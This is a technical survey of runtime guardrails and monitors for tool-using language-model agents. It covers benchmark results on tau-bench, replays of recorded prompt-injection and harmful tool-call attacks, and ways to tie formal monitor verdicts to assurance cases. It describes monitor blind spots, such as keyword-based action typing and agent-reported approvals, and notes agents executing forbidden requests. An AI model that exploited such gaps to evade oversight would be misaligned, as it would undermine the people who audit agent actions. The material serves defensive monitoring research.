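Xiao and colleagues report that ContrAgent was competitive with language-model judges, classifiers and other guardrails on four benchmarks, and that each check was orders of magnitude faster. They also write that Agent-C depends on control over the individual tokens a model generates, but only one of its two versions does. The other prompts the model again, so it also works with commercial models.

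### What Agent-C's 100% conformance means

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. They used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each set has a written policy, with rules such as requiring the agent to identify customers before discussing their orders. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, with DynaGuard (a language model that judges each call against the written policy) and with no guardrail. In the table, "followed" is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and "completed" is the share in which it both followed the policy and completed the task.

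| Model | Guardrail | Retail: followed | Retail: completed | Airline: followed | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
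| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

The figures of 100% are less impressive than they look. A program that discards every call that breaks the encoded policy will score 100% on that policy by construction. The result shows that the software works as designed, but several assumptions separate it from the claim that the agent follows the company's rules:

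- Kamath and colleagues encoded the written policies by hand. An agent can break a rule that the encoding omits and still score 100%.
- Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. If someone withdraws an approval between the check and the release, the payment still goes out.
- Approvals came from an extra tool, *action_confirmed*, which they added to the agent's own tools. A call to it shows that the agent reported an approval, which is weaker evidence than an entry from a separate approval system.
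- The proof that a whole session complies covers only sessions that end normally. If the agent stops before making a required follow-up call, the session ends in an error state.

The completion rates are more informative, because they also depend on τ-bench's own test of whether the task succeeded. Agent-C gave every model a higher completion rate than it had with no guardrail, although the gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on airline tasks was about the size of the measurement error. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on airline tasks with Qwen3-32B.

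Kamath and colleagues also wrote 34 tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 5 of 17 retail tasks and 2 of 17 airline tasks. With Agent-C, none of the models did so in any task. On its own, a result of 0 in 34 is compatible with a true rate of about 8%.

Dantas and colleagues describe another study on τ-bench, in which guardrails blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they went on to take other unsafe actions. Agent-C's results show that enforcement doesn't have to reduce task completion this much, but two studies with different guardrails can't establish how much it usually does.

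### Replaying recorded attacks

The replay study in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested MFOTL on recordings from three public collections, without running any agents. AgentDojo contains ordinary tasks and attacks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads. STAC contains 483 sequences of tool calls that look harmless one by one but end in a harmful step. R-Judge contains agent records that its creators labelled safe or unsafe.

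The researchers wrote five general rules of the form

G ∀a. (risky(a) → P approved(a)).

Each rule replaces *risky* with one type of action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or operating a device or changing its settings. Keywords in a tool's name determine its type, so a tool with "transfer" in its name counts as committing money.

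| Recordings | Number | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 483 | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary GPT-4o runs | 123 | 29.3% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 270 | 16.3% |

False alarms on 29.3% of ordinary runs are far too many for automatic blocking. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, only about one alarm in 42 would be correct. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs, because ordinary banking tasks often involve payments. In its travel tasks, which involve few payments or exports, they flagged 16.5% of attacks and 11.1% of ordinary runs. The detection rate on R-Judge is low for a different reason, which is that many of its unsafe records involve harmful advice or private information in a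 text, and rules about types of action can't detect these.

The alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks. Legitimate actions of a risky type may have triggered some of these early alarms, as in the ordinary runs, so the figure may overstate how useful the alarm is for prevention.

MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu agreed on the 347 STAC attacks, which is good evidence that they evaluated the formula correctly. But all three read the same prepared log, so their agreement is not evidence that the keywords gave each action the right type.

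The researchers tested the keywords separately on 54 hand-labelled tool names, and the types matched the labels exactly for 47. With other ways of assigning types, the AgentDojo detection rate ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and the false-alarm rate from 26.0% to 43.9%. In an early version, the letters "ack", meant to find acknowledgements, also matched unrelated Slack tools, and some read-only tools counted as approvals or payments. Correcting these errors raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%, without changing the formulas.

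### Why the rules became a check of action types

The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so P approved(a) is false at every event. The formula risky(a) → P approved(a) then has the same truth value as ¬risky(a), and the rule becomes

G ∀a. ¬risky(a).

The temporal operator does not affect the verdict, and the monitor raises an alarm at every action of a risky type. The same is true of nearly all the STAC recordings, since only 6 of the 483 contain a call to an approval tool.

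Better logging alone would not have solved this problem. Each AgentDojo run has a single user message, which sets the task, so the user never gets a chance to approve a proposed action. STAC has several user messages per recording, but only three recordings contain explicit permission before the harmful step. In τ-bench, the policy requires the agent to get confirmation before it changes any data, and 52.5% of the 1,980 recordings examined contain explicit permission before the change. However, τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would detect.

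None of the three attack collections has real timestamps either, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test time limits. In one log, MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after the user's consent and rejected the same export after 48 hours. This shows that MFOTL can express such limits, but not how often they are violated in practice.

The logic made more of a difference where the recordings contained relevant data. Instead of flagging every transfer without an approval, a refined rule flags only transfers to a payee who has not appeared earlier in the account data:

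G ∀p. (transfer(p) → P known_payee(p)).

A similar rule for e-mails requires the recipient to have appeared earlier in the user's contacts. The table compares the rules individually, so its rates differ from those for all five rules together.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer without an approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
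| Office work: any export without an approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work: e-mail to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

Refining the banking rule removed about a ninth of its detections and almost half of its false alarms. These rates come from only 25 ordinary banking runs and 46 office runs. Across all the models in AgentDojo, the refined rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 ordinary banking runs. It could not have added any, because it flags a subset of the transfers that the general rule flags.

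Rules of this kind depend on where the log's contents come from. A record that untrusted parties can write to is not evidence.

The researchers propose that future recordings include twelve fields for each event. The table shows how the payment company could use them.

| Fields | Use for the payment service |
|---|---|
| timestamp | check that an approval is less than 24 hours old |
| actor, tool, action | identify who requested, approved or released a payment |
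| object, recipient | identify the payment and the person who receives the money |
| approval_id | link a release to a particular approval |
| session_id | check whether a payee was known before the current session |
| state_before, state_after | check whether the money actually went out |
| source, trust_domain | check where a piece of data came from and whether to trust it |

The existing collections supply the tool, the action, and some of the objects and recipients. Ferrando's method needs events to be marked as attempts or completed actions, but the proposed list has no field for this. Comparing the two states can still show whether a payment went out. The list also has no field for amounts, so a monitor for the exposure limit in clause 2 would have to take them from the state fields.

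## Connecting formulas and verdicts to an assurance case

A monitor whose log has the right fields can evaluate clause 3, which requires someone other than the requester to approve each payment. But clause 3 is an English sentence in the company's assurance case, so somebody has to connect it to a formula and decide what happens to the clause when the monitor outputs false.

### What GSN and SACM record

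Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram language for arguments that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *GSN Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines six main elements. The last column applies them to clause 3.

| Element | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | a claim | Someone other than the requester approves each payment |
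| Strategy | the reasoning that links a goal to the goals below it | Consider each route by which money can leave |
| Solution | a reference to evidence | The monitor's log for September |
| Context | information needed to interpret a claim | An approval is an entry in the approvals table |
| Assumption | a statement deliberately left without support | Only members of staff can write to the table |
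| Justification | a reason for a claim or strategy | The bank's records list every route |

In GSN, one kind of arrow leads from a goal to whatever supports it, and another leads from the goal to its context. SCSC points out that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true.

The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium, maintains the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a data format for exchanging assurance cases between tools. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.3, from October 2023, as the current formal version and version 2.4, from September 2026, as a beta. In SACM, a GSN goal becomes a claim, and a GSN assumption becomes a claim with the status "assumed".

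SACM 2.3 also has features that are useful for monitoring. It provides other statuses for claims, including "needsSupport" and "defeated". A flag on the link from evidence to a claim can mark the evidence as counter-evidence, and one claim can be about another, for example about how confident the company is in it.

### Attaching a formula to the claim

*Syntax in YAML* describes a text format for GSN diagrams. In that format, the goal for clause 3 could look like this:

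```
G3:
  text: Someone other than the requester approves each payment
  supportedBy: [S1]
  inContextOf: [C1]
```

A program can read this file and report that strategy S1 is missing. But if an engineer replaces "other than" with "such as", the claim allows what it was meant to forbid, and the file is still valid.

SACM permits plain English too. In the 2017 beta of version 2.0, OMG stored a claim's text in an ordinary description and offered a way to build expressions from defined terms, without making it compulsory. In version 2.3, OMG lets users attach pairs of keys and values to any element. The company could use these pairs to attach the following to clause 3:

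| Key | Value |
|---|---|
| formula | G ∀p. release(p) → ∃r ∃m. ((P request(p, r)) ∧ (P[0,24] approve(p, m)) ∧ m ≠ r) |
| language | MFOTL, time in hours |
| observation | the version of the code that turns tool calls into *request*, *approve* and *release* |
| monitor | the name of the monitor and the log it reads |

SACM doesn't define these keys. Another company's tool could import the formula but would not know that it should evaluate it.

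Comparing the sentence with the formula also shows that the formula requires an approval within the last 24 hours, while the sentence has no time limit. If the approval is 25 hours old, the monitor outputs false even though the sentence is true. The company should either add the limit to the sentence or delete it from the formula.

### From English to a formula

Specification patterns can help an engineer write the formula. The engineer chooses a pattern, such as "precedence" or "response", and a scope, such as the whole execution or the time between two events. Clause 1 is a precedence pattern over the whole execution, which gives ¬released W approved. Without its deadline, the alert rule in clause 2 is a response pattern, which gives G(alert → F answered). The 97 formulas that Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart tested came from a collection of these patterns.

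Another aid is NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which lets engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETish. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, by Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, applies FRET to Troupe, a NASA project in which several rovers map an area together. A FRETish requirement has up to six fields, three of them mandatory. The table shows a Troupe requirement for LOCIO, the software that determines a rover's position, next to the alert rule from clause 2.

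| Field | Mandatory | Troupe | Clause 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| scope | no | (empty: the whole execution) | (empty: the whole execution) |
| condition | no | whenever pos_qf_critical | whenever alert |
| component | yes | LOCIO | payment_service |
| shall | yes | shall | shall |
| timing | no | within 1 seconds | within 300 seconds |
| response | yes | satisfy pos_qf_low | satisfy answered |

Read from top to bottom, the last column is the sentence "whenever alert payment_service shall within 300 seconds satisfy answered". In the notation used earlier, with one position per second, it means

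G(alert → F[0,300] answered).

FRET also produces a past-time version. For clause 2, it is equivalent to

G(P[300,300] alert → P[0,300] answered).

If there was an alert exactly 300 seconds ago, there has been an answer since.

FRETish cannot express clause 3, because its conditions and responses are yes-or-no expressions without variables for payments and people. An engineer has to write the formula for this clause directly in MFOTL.

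### Catching a wrong formula

A FRETish requirement has an exact meaning, but it may not be the one the engineer intended. The original English version of the Troupe requirement requires a flag if the position quality "remains critical and does not become low" for more than a second. The levels are critical, low and good. Suppose only one level can apply at a time and the quality jumps from critical straight to good. It no longer remains critical, so the English version raises no flag. The FRETish version requires "low" within a second, so the improvement violates it.

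FRET has a simulator that can expose such mistakes. The engineer draws a timeline of when each signal is true, and FRET shows whether the requirement holds. For clause 2, she can put an alert at second 0 and an answer at second 300, which should pass, then move the answer to second 301, which should fail. If she puts alerts at seconds 0 and 100 and a single answer at second 200, the requirement still holds. She then has to decide whether one answer should be enough for two alerts.

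*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* contains a clearer mismatch. Its example is a robot that inspects a nuclear storage facility and should slow down when it measures warning-level radiation. One property has the description "Guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers entry into Caution mode", but the formula is

P≥1[F (rad = 1 ∧ sw = 1)],

where rad = 1 means warning-level radiation and sw = 1 means Caution mode. This requires the two to coincide at least once. A robot that slows down at the first warning and ignores the next ten satisfies it, and a robot that never meets any radiation violates it. The formula G(rad = 1 → F sw = 1) inside the probability operator would be closer, although it still needs an exception for a robot in Emergency Retrieval mode, which it never leaves. A simulated run with two warnings would have revealed the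 problem.

A language model can also draft the formula. Its average accuracy on a set of test sentences would not settle whether this particular formula is correct, so the draft needs the same checks as a human one. For LTL, a useful extra check is to get two independent drafts and have a program search for a trace on which they differ. Suppose the drafts for clause 1 are

¬released W approved and ¬released U approved.

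The two drafts differ on a trace with no approvals and no releases. The second draft is false there because "until" requires an approval to happen eventually. A service that pays nobody doesn't break clause 1, so the second draft is wrong. A person still has to make that judgment, but it is about a concrete trace and requires no knowledge of temporal logic. The check can't detect a mistake that both drafts share. No complete version of it exists for MFOTL, because no algorithm can compare every pair of first-order formulas.

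### NASA's chain from assurance case to monitor

In Troupe, FRET is one link in a chain that starts with the assurance case and ends on a screen in the control room:

1. Engineers use AdvoCATE, NASA's assurance-case tool, to draw each hazard with its causes and the controls that should prevent it. They then choose quantities that show whether the controls work, such as the number of position errors detected.
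2. They write the requirements for the controls in FRET.
3. A tool called Ogma combines these requirements with a database that says which software message carries each signal. It generates a monitor in the stream language Copilot, which compiles to C code with bounded memory. A second monitor, R2U2, evaluates metric temporal logic formulas.
4. The rover sends the verdicts to the ground station, which displays them next to its other data.

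Ogma's database records part of the observation function, so an auditor can inspect that part. Copilot includes a verifier that proves the C code matches the Copilot specification. These checks cover the later steps but not the first, which is translating an English claim into a FRETish sentence.

Sljivo and colleagues tested the monitors on one rover, which they left on a table, moved around and carried away. The Copilot monitor counted violations when the position and speed estimates became unreasonable. The requirement about critical position quality was never violated after startup, but it applies only when the quality becomes critical, which never happened. The test therefore provided almost no evidence about recovery from bad position data. A monitor should also count how often a requirement's condition was true.

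Some quantities in the assurance case are harder to measure. The engineers initially estimated that two of the controls would each catch 99% of large position errors. A monitor can count the errors that a control catches, but not the ones that both the control and the monitor miss. Checking the 99% estimate therefore requires an independent record of the rover's true position.

The chain also does not feed its results back into the AdvoCATE assurance case it started from. That is future work, so someone has to read the screen and update the argument by hand.

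### Reopening a claim

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* proposes a way to close this gap with labels inside the GSN diagram. A goal can have an identifier that links it to a monitor's log, the condition that the monitor checks, and an estimate of how much work it would take to replace the goal's evidence. The framework has two kinds of monitor:

- An assumption monitor checks a condition that the original argument relied on. If the condition fails, the goal gets the label "Reopened", and the log goes with it.
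- A confidence monitor tracks a score for the goal. If the score falls below a threshold, for example 0.95, the goal goes back for review.

After an update to the system or a persistent alarm, engineers classify the affected goals as valid, invalid or uncertain. They then replace the missing evidence in an order that depends on cost and safety.

For the payment service, an entry that the agent writes in the approvals table undermines the argument for clause 3 but does not necessarily make the clause false, so its SACM status should be "needsSupport". If the monitor for clause 3 finds a payment that its requester approved, the log is counter-evidence and the status should be "defeated".

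Only the design phase of the framework exists. A plugin reruns the probabilistic model checker PRISM whenever an engineer saves a changed property, and rebuilds the corresponding part of the argument in AdvoCATE's format. This keeps the argument consistent with the formulas, even when a formula is wrong, like the radiation formula above. Engineers still insert the labels by hand, and the monitors are future work.

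### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, connects measurements to claims through safety performance indicators (SPIs). Each SPI belongs to a particular claim in the safety case and compares a measured quantity with a threshold. If the threshold is violated, so is the claim. Lagging SPIs count harm that has already happened, such as wrongful releases. Leading SPIs give earlier warnings and, for the payment service, could include the share of fraud alerts that staff answer with less than 30 seconds to spare, calculated from the robustness value of the deadline.

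In a purely qualitative argument, an SPI can only refute its claim or leave it unchanged, so a year without violations has no visible effect. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each claim a set of numbers that monitoring can raise or lower.

Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r supporting and s opposing observations,

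- belief = r/(r + s + 2),
- disbelief = s/(r + s + 2),
- uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

The 2 is the usual choice for a yes-or-no question. It makes uncertainty equal to 1 before any observation. For clause 3, each released payment counts as one observation, supporting if the payment had a valid approval and opposing if it did not.

| Valid approvals | Violations | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
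|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0 | 0.980 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 98 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 9,998 | 0 | 0.9998 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 9,998 | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

### One violation of a "never" claim

Clause 3 allows no exceptions, so one self-approved payment refutes it permanently. In the table, the same payment lowers belief from 0.980 to 0.970. With a threshold of 0.95, a confidence monitor would reopen the claim only at the fourth violation. After 9,998 valid approvals, reopening the claim would take 525 violations.

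The scores describe the share of payments that comply, whereas the monitor's verdict concerns whether every payment complies. With these settings, an opinion corresponds to a probability distribution over that share, and the expected share after 98 valid approvals is 99%. Under the same distribution, the probability that the next n payments all comply is 99/(99 + n), which is about 1% for a day with 10,000 payments. A belief of 0.98 is therefore reasonable for "almost all payments have a valid approval" but far too high for "every payment has a valid approval", even if no violation has occurred yet.

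Herd and colleagues collect observations in separate windows of, for example, ten. They want violations to have an immediate effect, so they update the claim in two steps. The first step adds the window's evidence to the earlier evidence. The second moves part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the window's evidence of violations, and leaves uncertainty unchanged.

As a rough example, suppose 89 valid approvals support the claim, and the next window contains nine more and one violation. The first step gives the second row of the table, with a belief of 0.970. The window's own disbelief is 1/12, or 0.083. If the second step moves that fraction of the belief to disbelief, belief falls to 0.889 and disbelief rises to 0.091. With a threshold of 0.95, a single violation would now reopen the claim.

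But the score also recovers. In this example, belief rises back above 0.95 after 13 windows without a violation, or about 19 minutes at 10,000 payments a day. Recovery makes sense for a sensor, whose condition can improve, but not for clause 3 as written, because later approvals do not change the fact that a requester approved her own payment.

The company can avoid the conflict by keeping two claims. Clause 3 gets the status "defeated" at the first violation and keeps it. A score or a confidence interval can support a separate claim that the share of payments without a valid approval is below some limit. After fixing the cause, the company can make a new "never" claim that starts on the repair date, and the old violation remains on record.

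### What counts as a supporting observation

A score also depends on what the monitor counts. Herd and colleagues tested their method in a driving simulator, on a neural network that detects traffic cones at construction sites. Before deployment, the network had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.66%. From these counts, the researchers calculated a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance, then added some uncertainty for the quality of the data.

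During the simulated drive, each camera frame was one observation, which opposed the claim if the network missed at least half of the nearby cones and supported it otherwise. Belief in the claim fell when violations occurred and then recovered slowly, as intended. But the initial belief was based on a detection rate of 95.66%, which these observations don't measure. A network that misses 40% of the cones in every frame never violates the SPI, so monitoring would increase confidence in the claim. Frames without any cones also count as support, so an hour on an empty road would make the network look better at finding cones.

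For clause 3, the company should therefore count released payments, not all events in the log. The method also assumes that its windows are independent, which may not hold when one cone hides another for many frames.

Like the pedestrian rule in the previous section, this SPI needs true positions, which only the simulator could supply. The data for Clause 3 is easier to get because the approval system records who approved what.

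### Safety cases for frontier AI

Safety cases for the most capable AI models make broader claims than clause 3. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that the risk is not unacceptable. Neither that proposal nor the definition of a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) requires a developer to write any claim as a formula.

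A formula would not help much with the top claim of an assurance case, that the risk is acceptable, because events in a log can't establish that. Monitors can check claims lower in the case, such as "all of the model's tool calls pass through the approval system".

The central requirement of OpenAI's September 2026 proposal, documentation before a training run continues, has the same structure as clause 1. One could write it as

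G ∀x. continue(x) → P documented(x),

where x is a training run. A monitor could stop a run that has no documentation, but it could not judge whether the argument in the document is any good.
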